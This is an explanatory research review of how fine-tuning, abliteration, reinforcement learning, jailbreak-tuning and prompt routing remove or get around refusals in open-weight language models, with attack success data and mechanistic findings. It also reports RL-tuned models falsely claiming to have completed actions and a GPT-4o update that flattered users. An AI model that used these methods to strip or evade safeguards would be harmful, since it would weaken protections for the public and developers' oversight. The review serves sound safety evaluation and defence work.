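# Fine-tuning and prompt-routing attacks on open-weight AI models

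## Open-weight models, refusals and the two kinds of attack

Fine-tuning attacks and prompt-routing attacks are two ways to get harmful help from AI models trained to refuse it. In a fine-tuning attack, someone downloads a model and trains it a little more until it stops refusing. In a prompt-routing attack, someone spreads a task over several models so that no single refusal stops the whole task. Both rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. The attacks have become more pressing as these models have come to trail the best commercial systems by only months.

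The models in this report are language models, which write by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it uses to make each prediction from the text so far. Anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can run their own copy of the model. Open-weight models have published weights, but "open source" usually means more than that. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves, and some attach restrictive licences. The weights of closed models stay on the company's computers, and customers use the models through an app or an API, which lets their own programs send in text and get text back.

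### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text. The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives, and may well continue a question with more questions. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. To turn the base model into an assistant, developers train it further on sample conversations and reward the kinds of answers they want. Some of those conversations pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. The model therefore learns to refuse late in training, and most of its earlier knowledge remains, which is part of why refusals are so easy to remove.

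Such further training on a smaller set of examples or rewards is called fine-tuning. As in the earlier training, each step runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The procedure is the same whatever the examples are for, so a hospital can use it to get better medical notes, a developer to add refusals, and an attacker to remove them.

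Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computer memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of that cost. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, untouched and trains two thin matrices beside it: $B$, of size $d \times r$, and $A$, of size $r \times k$, where $r$ is small. The model then computes with

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is a square matrix with 4,096 rows, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 8$, the two added matrices hold 65,536 in total, about 0.4% as many. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for attacks of this kind, uses "tampering" to mean changing a model's weights or internal activations in a way that weakens its safeguards. It names LoRA and abliteration among the methods that have made tampering more accessible. Abliteration edits the weights, without any training, to remove an internal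 direction that refusal depends on.

### Safeguards in the weights and around them

A model's tendency to refuse requests is stored in its weights. Most of the other protections on a commercial model depend on the company hosting it, so they are lost when someone downloads the weights and runs the model themselves. A hosting company may filter prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the customer. It can also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns over weeks, ask customers to identify themselves, and close accounts.

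All of this is separate software that the company chooses to run. On a private machine, the owner decides what runs. Developers can publish their filters along with the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think this is worth doing, but they add that a user with the model can trivially disable the filters. The user can run the model without them. Account monitoring has no equivalent on a private machine.

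Refusals offer limited protection in open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. AISI's testers hardly needed to do so. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the two open models they examined, occasionally refused a task, they got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

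Developers also cannot undo a mistake in an open model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded more than 3 million times a month by Casper and colleagues' count. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, and Bengio and colleagues consider that a real obstacle for casual users. Deletion does little to stop a determined person who has kept a copy or can find one elsewhere.

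Fine-tuning can strip safeguards from closed models as well as open-weight ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes this argument, noting that many companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API and that researchers have stripped safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo that way. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, test the resulting model and withdraw it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once someone has downloaded the weights. The company's checks are imperfect, because attackers have found ways to disguise harmful examples.

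The freedom to run and modify open-weight models also lets a clinic keep patient data on its own machines, speakers of a neglected language adapt a model to their needs when nobody would have built one for them, and outside researchers study how models work. These attacks therefore don't in themselves make open release a mistake.

### The attacker's position

Hossain and colleagues assume the worst case for an open model, in which the attacker can read and alter every weight and internal activation, and can try many variants of an attack and keep the most damaging. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker has only standard API access to a closed model. The attacker runs an open model, the orchestrator, which holds the whole task and sends questions to the stronger closed model, the consultant. The attacker chooses what each question reveals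 but cannot change the consultant's weights, filters or instructions, and the consultant may refuse any question.

The attack must also involve something the attacker cannot do alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) point out in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that a person who could already write the harmful output could ask any model to copy it out, which would make "misuse" meaningless. They see this limit arising naturally when the attacker wants the work automated, with no human intervention along the way, or when the models can do things the human can't.

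Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that safety tests routinely leave the attacker's limits vague, and proposes describing attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These details matter because an attack that needs a specialist and a rack of processors is little evidence of what a lone amateur could do. With open weights, though, developers can't choose which of these attackers they face, because one release reaches attackers of every level at once, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes. An amateur can also skip the hard part by downloading a model that someone more skilled has already modified. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable the safeguards and then shared.

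Developers can also remove safeguards by accident. A company may fine-tune a model on harmless material, such as customer-service transcripts, and find that it now answers requests it used to refuse. Hossain and colleagues distinguish accidental from malicious tampering by intent, but in practice the two also differ in effort. A developer who wants a good customer-service bot runs the training once or a few times, while an attacker searches for whatever does the most damage. A safeguard that survives accidental tampering may easily fail against an attacker, so testing it only with harmless fine-tuning will make it look stronger than it is.

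### Two families of attack, three kinds of routing

Fine-tuning attacks belong to a wider group of attacks that work on the model itself. Abliteration is a closely related method. Prefilling, where the user writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues it, is more loosely related because it doesn't change the weights.

Prompt routing splits a task among models and leaves the stronger model unmodified. Jones and colleagues describe an attacker with a set of models $\mathcal{M}$. At turn $n$, the attacker uses everything seen so far to pick a model $m_n$ and a prompt $x_n$, and receives the output $o_n = m_n(x_n)$. A test $r$ returns 1 if an output is what the attacker wanted and 0 if it isn't. The attacker wins if $r(o_n) = 1$ within $N$ turns and otherwise gives up. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only one model, this is the familiar case of someone trying to misuse a chatbot.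 The attacker gains from combining models with different strengths, typically a capable one that refuses and a weak one that doesn't. Many harmful tasks have hard but innocent parts, which the attacker can send to the capable model, and easy but plainly malicious parts, which can go to the weak one.

In a prompt-routing attack, the attacker routes prompts between whole models. "Routing" has two other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, a company that offers several models uses software called a router to decide which model receives each prompt. The router might, for instance, send easy-looking prompts to a cheap model and hard-looking ones to an expensive model. The customer doesn't choose the model, but the wording of a prompt can influence the choice, and some models may be less well guarded than others.

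Routing also happens inside single models. Many large open-weight models are "mixtures of experts", whose layers contain many small sub-networks and a gate that selects a few of them for each token. People who run such a model themselves can interfere with the gate. This is a form of tampering and has more in common with abliteration than with splitting up a task, which is also called routing.

### Measuring harm and ability

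The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge, human or automatic, rates as answered. This rate can depend heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One of the attacks translated the request into a language that is rare in training data. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when the judge only looked for stock phrases of refusal, but in only 4 (2.7%) when a language model graded the answers for useful content. The researchers read the final answers from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 neither refused nor helped, but just translated the request back into English.

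The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Many studies count a request as answered if any of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has probability $p$ of succeeding, then the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds is $1 - (1 - p)^K$. At $p = 0.01$, ninety attempts raise this probability to about 60%, even though the attack itself hasn't improved. Two success rates are comparable only if the judge and the number of attempts are the same.

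A better judge is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built because they kept finding celebrated jailbreaks that produced rubbish. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

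$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for conviction scores $(0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625$. A model that averages 0.6 over many requests may therefore have answered all of them moderately well, rather than answering only 60% of them.

Compared with the ratings of five human labellers, searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by an average of 0.48 on the same 0-to-1 scale, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. These figures come from StrongREJECT's own developers, but later work broadly supports them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. StrongREJECT came second on both, agreeing with the human labels 89.5% and 93.0% of the time. JADES came first, with 92.3% and 95.2%, but one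 of the two sets came from its own designers.

Even a high StrongREJECT score is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Souly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. The score shows that a model is willing and coherent, but not that it can help with something difficult, and attacks can damage that ability. Hossain and colleagues therefore count tampering as successful only if compliance rises while general ability largely survives. In their main comparison, they allow a relative drop of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. When they removed this limit, some models looked very harmful by StrongREJECT but had lost much of the competence that would make them useful.

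The relevant quantity for routing attacks is capability uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with a given model or method that they could not do without it. Russinovich and colleagues measure it by running the same orchestrator and supporting software with and without the consultant. If the orchestrator can complete the task alone, the consultant has provided no uplift, even if it answered freely.

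### How far open models trail closed ones

Removing refusals gives an attacker only what the open model can already do. The further that model trails the best closed models, the less the attacker gets from it and the more there is to gain from consulting a closed one. At the end of 2026 the gap is short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a common index on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures count only public releases, so open models may be further behind the ones companies have in-house.

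Open models' lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag in general ability at four months in May 2026. For cyber skills, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in July using its own tests, down from 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025. In October, Epoch's Barry found a cyber lag of 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the leading open model.

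Tests with public questions may somewhat overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that they trailed closed models by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. Some developers may have trained, knowingly or not, on material similar to the public questions, which would explain the difference.

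## How fine-tuning removes refusals

Fine-tuning lowers a model's prediction error on the examples it is given, and nothing in the procedure preserves behavior learned in earlier training. Refusals weaken quickly if those examples answer harmful requests, and they often weaken even when every example is harmless.

### What a training step changes

A training example consists of a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$, which is a string of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. For each token the model, with weights $\theta$, computes a probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ from the prompt and the tokens before it. The standard objective, cross-entropy, is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, averaged over the training set $D$:

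$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

A token that the model already expects adds almost nothing to this sum. A token with probability 0.99 adds 0.01, while one with probability 0.001 adds 6.9. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the sum fastest, so the unlikely tokens account for most of the change.

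When a model reliably refuses a request, only the opening of a compliant answer is unlikely. The rest is ordinary explanatory text, which the model learned to write long before it learned to refuse. Because the model generates each token from the previous ones, changing the opening changes the rest of the answer.

Some invented numbers show how sharp the effect can be. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 95% of the time when it receives a certain harmful request. The log-odds of a refusal are then $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$. (Log-odds are a convenient scale here, because the network gives every possible token a score, and the difference between two scores is the log-odds of one token against the other.) If training lowers the log-odds by 5, to $-2.06$, the chance of a refusal becomes

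$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{2.06}} \approx 0.11.$$

Suppose also that 90% of answers with a compliant opening are harmful, compared with 2% of those that open with a refusal, and that training changes neither figure. The share of harmful answers then rises from about 6% to about 80%, even though the model has learned nothing new about the subject of the request and training has only made it more likely to open with compliance.

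### Early findings

By 2024, researchers knew that fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) recounts that as few as ten harmful examples were enough to make a refusing model comply. LoRA made the attack cheap, and in 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used it to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then Meta's largest chat model. Fine-tuning on harmless data could also erode refusals.

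These studies mostly measured behaviour, and a refusal rate can't show whether a model has stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or still distinguishes them as well as before and answers anyway. Much of the later work investigates which of these happens. It also covers ways of changing the weights other than training on supervised examples.

### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that a little fine-tuning can remove refusals because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. In the extreme case, a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of zero, so the whole answer also has a probability of zero. If that token is forced, the model completes the answer with certainty.

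Even a model without safety training can continue a refusal if its answer begins with one. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests in a standard test set, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with a few words of apology and refusal. For Google's Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. To produce refusals, a developer therefore needs to train in little more than the opening words. Prefilling, or writing the start of the model's answer, can also make a safety-trained model give harmful answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given forty.

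Qi and colleagues then followed a fine-tuning attack on the same chat model, using 100 harmful examples. Attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss, the gradients and the changes in the model's output probabilities were all largest at the first few tokens. To test whether the damage happened there, they repeated the training with a penalty on changing the probabilities of the first five tokens. Attack success reached only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is good evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals mainly by changing the first few tokens, but the penalty doesn't defend an open-weight model, since an attacker would leave it out.

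Ordinary safety training does little to change a model's answers beyond their opening words. The people who write sample answers for supervised training don't start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse, so the model gets no examples of doing this. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, but once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

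Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, formalise a related argument. After the first words of a refusal, the base model already predicts the next ones well, so they contribute little to learning. If it gives the right token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions at that position is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the weights affect the output scores. The factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 0.14 at $\epsilon = 0.01$ but rises to 1 at $\epsilon = 0.5$, where the bound is too loose to be informative. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities they measured in two Llama models were nearer to 0.5 than to 1, so the theorem describes an idealised model. Their measurements do support the weaker claim that later tokens are much easier to predict than the first few. *Rethinking Deep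 Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had also traced the problem to gradients concentrated on early positions.

This account explains less of what happens later in an answer. If an attack changed only the opening, restoring the opening should restore the refusal. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) tested this by giving attacked models the beginning of a genuine refusal. Even with 50 tokens of refusal, the normalised rate of unsafe completions stayed at around 50%. By contrast, Qi and colleagues' base models almost always stayed safe when given just a few words of refusal. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is rough, but the attacks seem to have altered more than the opening.

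A refusal can also fail halfway without any change to the weights. Lyu and colleagues found that someone who controls the text of a partly written refusal could steer Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Gemma model back towards harmful answers more than 75% of the time. Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings, which reduced the success rate of prefilling to below 5%, but the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) similarly distinguishes attacks with harmless data, which mostly affect the first tokens and fail if an intact model begins the answer, from fine-tuning whose effects extend deeper into the answer.

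The first tokens therefore explain the speed of these attacks better than their full extent.

### Erosion by harmless data

The loss of refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data is harder to explain, because none of the examples shows the model helping with anything dangerous. One explanation was gradient conflict, in which a few unusual examples in an otherwise innocent dataset push the weights against earlier safety training. If so, removing those examples should preserve the refusals.

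Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, compared fine-tuning on the examples that conflicted most with safety training, on those that conflicted least, and on a random selection. All three reduced refusals to a similar degree, so conflicting examples may be sufficient to cause the damage but clearly aren't necessary. In the worst case, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from near zero to 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

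Guo and colleagues also tracked how the choice between refusing and complying develops from layer to layer by converting the model's intermediate activations into scores for possible next words. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. Starting responses with a fixed refusal phrase cut attack success by 50% without further training, and a few safety examples could restore refusals. Both results suggest that fine-tuning had not erased the model's ability to detect harm.

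Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in a larger experiment, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fitted probes to each of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, in this case to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless data, which gave 138 altered versions, and applied the original probes to these without refitting them. This tested whether the information was still in the same place in the activations, whereas refitting the probes would have shown only that it was still present in some form.

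In all 138 models, the probes at the last token of the request separated harmful from harmless requests as well as they had before fine-tuning. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the time, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The separation shrank at the last formatting token before the answer, where the model computes its first word. In the models whose refusals had weakened, it fell to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the others. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained at this token (rank correlation −0.87). At the last token of the request, compliance and separation were unrelated.

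Fine-tuning would be expected to cause some change at the position just before the answer, because it trains the model on answers and the model predicts their first word from that position. To account for this, Cao and colleagues used a second probe that detected whether a request was long or short. Its accuracy also fell at that position, but didn't track refusals nearly as closely as the first probe's did. Probes can't show whether the model uses the information they detect.

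The two studies disagree somewhat about where in the network the change occurs. Guo and colleagues place it in the final layers, partly because swapping in activations from the intact model had its largest effect there. But activations after the last layer depend on every earlier layer, so this test is weak evidence of where the change begins. Cao and colleagues' evidence for an earlier start seems stronger. They found that models with weakened and intact refusals diverged between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, depending on the model.

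Other work also separates detecting harm from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found one internal direction for each. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' judgement of harm. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), researchers disabled the components that produce refusals and then amplified the harm signal by a factor of up to 20, but the refusals did not return. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the harm signal grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, when read at suitable points.

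How much fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals depends on the kind of harmless data used. Cao and colleagues counted refusals as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instructions with answers, including coding instructions, weakened refusals in 54 of 63 LoRA runs on seven of the models. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly did not, but maths raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Runs that differed only in their random seed finished as much as 26 points apart, so a company that has tested one fine-tuned model can't assume that a second run of the same training is equally safe.

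LoRA offers a little protection against losing refusals by accident. After fine-tuning on the same instruction data, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests when trained with LoRA and 54% to 84% when all its weights were trained. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA slowed the early collapse in refusals, but that its advantage shrank as the data grew.

Another precaution is to freeze the weights that matter most for safety. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, froze such weights in a Llama-2-7B model before training it on an ordinary task. The model's harmfulness score, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, was 53.84 with nothing frozen. Freezing 10% of the parameters lowered it to 33.95, and freezing 50% lowered it only to 18.43. The weights that support refusals are evidently spread widely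 through the model. *Beyond Safe Data* describes a theory that offers a broader reason for the fragility. The theory treats a model as elastic, so that further training pulls it back towards what it learned from its enormous pretraining set, and the behaviour that rests on the least data is lost first.

Results are more mixed for published models than for laboratory runs. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited public derivatives of two small models. The eight in the Llama-3.2-1B group scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than Meta's chat version. Excluding the base model, which never had the chat version's safety training, the average loss is about 3.1 points. One derivative scored 6.2 points higher than the chat version. The Qwen group's average safety score didn't fall. Harmless fine-tuning can erode safety, but many fine-tuned models don't become less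 safe.

### Three routes to compliance

Supervised fine-tuning is one of several ways to make a model comply. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared it with reinforcement learning and abliteration on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The supervised version uses the cross-entropy objective above, with harmful answers as the targets. Reinforcement learning needs only the requests. The model writes several answers to each one, a second model gives each answer a reward $R(x, y)$ for how fully it complies, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected reward

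$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y)\right].$$

Abliteration starts from a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $r$ that is closely tied to refusing. The attacker then replaces selected weight matrices $W$ with

$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top}W.$$

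For any input, this edit subtracts the part of the matrix's output that lies along $r$. If $r$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the original matrix outputs $(5, 0)$, the part along $r$ is $3r = (1.8, 2.4)$. The edited matrix outputs $(3.2, -2.4)$, which has no component along $r$. The edited matrices can still pass on other information, but they can no longer add to the signal that later layers turn into a refusal.

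All three routes brought both models close to the maximum on a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5, but the models differed greatly in other respects. The table gives percentages for following instructions (IFEval), school maths (GSM8K) and coding (HumanEval), where higher is better. The last column shows how often a model went along with questions about things that don't exist, so lower is better.

| Model | Version | Instructions | Maths | Coding | Accepts invented things |
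|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | 68.9 | 83.8 | 85.4 | 60.8 |
| Qwen | Reinforcement learning | 66.8 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 98.8 |
| Qwen | Abliteration | 69.5 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen | Supervised | 24.9 | 74.6 | 71.3 | 96.8 |
| Llama | Original | 60.3 | 76.9 | 68.3 | 16.0 |
| Llama | Reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 77.5 | 68.9 | 97.0 |
| Llama | Abliteration | 60.9 | 77.0 | 66.5 | 12.5 |
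| Llama | Supervised | 23.6 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 98.3 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the Llama model could no longer do school maths or write working code, so an attacker would gain little from its willingness to comply with harmful requests. This would presumably not count as successful tampering by Hossain and colleagues' standard. The other two methods barely affected these abilities, although reinforcement learning lowered the Llama model's scores by 10 points on a test of truthfulness and 15 on one of social bias.

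Kabir and Tiganj then had the models judge harmful requests instead of answering them. Each model rated how badly a request broke safety policy, how firmly an assistant should refuse it, and how much dangerous help it sought. After reinforcement learning, both models rated the requests much as the originals did, but still complied when given the same requests directly. Abliteration left the Llama model's ratings nearly intact but weakened the Qwen model's. Supervised fine-tuning caused the ratings to collapse in both models.

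A model that can barely follow instructions will do badly on any questionnaire, so the collapse in the scores of Kabir and Tiganj's models may not mean that supervised fine-tuning destroyed their recognition of harm. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which harm could still be read from the activations at the end of a request, even after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Kabir and Tiganj's models may well have kept this information too, but lost the ability to report it.

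In a related test, Kabir and Tiganj prompted the models to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering it. This prompt lowered the harmfulness score of the Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning from 5.0 to 1.0, the lowest possible, but lowered the score of the supervised fine-tuned version only from 4.8 to 4.1. Kabir and Tiganj interpret this as a general difference between the two training methods. Their Llama results don't support that interpretation, because the score fell from 5.0 to 2.7 after reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 after supervised fine-tuning. Such a prompt also wouldn't protect against an attacker, because the attacker controls the prompts.

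As a side effect, reinforcement learning taught the models to comply with everything, including requests they had no means of carrying out. They claimed to have completed actions in the outside world and made up details about things that don't exist. These false claims are an unreliable sign of tampering because further training can reduce them. A short round that rewarded honesty about limits cut the Llama model's acceptance of invented things from 97% to 2%, though the Qwen model's fell only to 79%. Both models remained nearly as willing to help with harm as before.

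When Kabir and Tiganj rewarded compliance in just one category of harm, such as deception, the resulting models complied across 16 categories, with an average score of about 4.6 out of 5. Training on privacy requests was the main exception. This broad compliance fits the idea that different harmful requests largely trigger the same refusal response.

The comparison covers only two fairly small models, with one training run for each method. The supervised and reinforcement-learning runs also differed in the size and number of their updates, so some of the damage from supervised fine-tuning may come from the intensity of the training. Stopping early left compliance noticeably lower, while continuing did more damage. The ranking of the three routes might well change with gentler training or larger models.

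Kabir and Tiganj also put the original refusal direction back into the activations. Refusals largely returned in the abliterated models, so at this size a single direction accounts for most of what abliteration removes. Refusals came back only partly after reinforcement learning and did not return after supervised fine-tuning.

### One direction or many

Arditi and colleagues (2024) established the method. They removed refusals from 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and found that editing a few neighbouring layers could be enough. Two studies in 2025 found that refusal involves several directions within a layer. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) extended this research to 24 open-weight models from ten developers, ranging from 0.6 billion parameters to about a trillion in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The three researchers work for Cracken AI, a security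 company that wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking and still refuse other harmful requests.

Editing a few neighbouring layers no longer worked well in many of these models. The refusal signal was spread over much of the network, especially in large mixture-of-experts models, where other experts can partly compensate for what an edit removes. Edits to a narrow set of layers also did poorly in some models with 8 billion parameters, so size doesn't fully explain the result.

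If refusal has several components, an edit might remove some and leave others. Hadetskyi and colleagues estimated a separate refusal direction for each subject in five of the models and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The directions for illegal goods and violence were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.94. The cybersecurity direction was the most distinct, with similarities between 0.56 and 0.70 to the others.

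In Kimi K2, the researchers removed mainly the refusals of cybersecurity requests. On their own test questions, these refusals fell from 100% to 7%, while the model still refused all requests for explicit content and 75% of those about violence. The effect was far from limited to cybersecurity, since refusals of privacy violations fell to 44%. It was also much weaker on established benchmarks, where refusals of cybercrime requests fell from 88% to 51% and those of chemical and biological requests from 100% to 88%. The edited model complied most readily with requests similar to the ones used to find the direction, which probably explains much of the gap between the two tests.

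These figures are based on matching stock refusal phrases, so they don't measure how much help the models gave. The edits did little damage to general knowledge. The largest loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was 2.8 percentage points, and every other model lost at most 0.6.

The 24 models changed by widely different amounts, and size was a poor predictor of how much. Total refusals fell by up to 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B but only 1.4 in the larger Qwen3-14B, and Mistral-Large, with 123 billion parameters, didn't change at all. Hadetskyi and colleagues think the method of safety training is the best predictor. That is hard to establish from 24 models when each developer tends to use its own method, and the two Qwen models changed by very different amounts despite having the same kind of safety training. A model that withstood this edit may still lose its refusals to another. Hadetskyi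 and colleagues point out that other abliteration tools can remove refusals from Mistral-Large, although those tools remove them on every subject at once.

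## How well the attacks work across models

Developers rarely publish tests of how well their open-weight models resist tampering. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning attacks on it before release. In TamperBench, presented in August 2026 at the data-mining conference KDD, Hossain and colleagues tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, and every model was vulnerable to at least one.

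### Nine attacks on 21 models

The models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and belong to the Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Eight are base models, eight are the post-trained chat versions, and five are copies of one Llama chat model to which researchers had added defences.

Two of the attacks imitate accidental tampering by training the model on harmless text, one by adjusting all its weights and the other with LoRA. Another two use the same two methods to train the model on harmful requests with compliant answers. A fifth uses harmful examples in French, because earlier work found that fine-tuning in one language can weaken refusals in others.

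Three more attacks are variants of jailbreak-tuning, a method from *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). The attacker adds a jailbreak to the harmful requests in the training data, so the model learns to be especially susceptible to it. The attacker then adds the same jailbreak to requests when using the finished model. The jailbreak can be a fixed trigger phrase, an innocent-looking remark about style, or an appeal that sets the model's helpfulness against its caution, which Murphy and colleagues call "competing objectives".

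The ninth attack doesn't change the model's weights. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The attacker adds embeddings that needn't correspond to any real word and adjusts them until the model starts to comply.

How well a fine-tuning attack works depends on settings such as how fast and how long the attacker trains. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran 40 trials for each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, using software that chose new settings based on earlier results. They tested the embedding attack with only one configuration because each run took seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning run. Searching for better settings might have made the embedding attack look stronger.

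### Why lost ability has to count

For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues reported the highest StrongREJECT score among trials in which the model lost at most 10% of its original MMLU-Pro accuracy. For a model that started at 45%, they counted only trials that ended at 40.5% or higher.

Without the limit, the full fine-tuning run with the highest harmfulness score for Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Guessing would score around 10%, since the questions have up to ten options. The resulting model would readily answer harmful requests, but there would be little reason to trust its answers. Loosening the limit to 20% also raised the harmfulness scores, most noticeably for the 0.6-billion- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, so some of the apparent harm at looser limits comes from damaged models.

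MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for general ability. Tampering cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10% in 28 cases. In 79% to 89% of these, depending on the test, its scores for following instructions, conversation, maths and coding also fell by at least 10%. But changes in MMLU-Pro scores did not correlate with changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. A model that stays within the MMLU-Pro limit has probably kept most of its general ability, but it may have lost a particular specialist skill.

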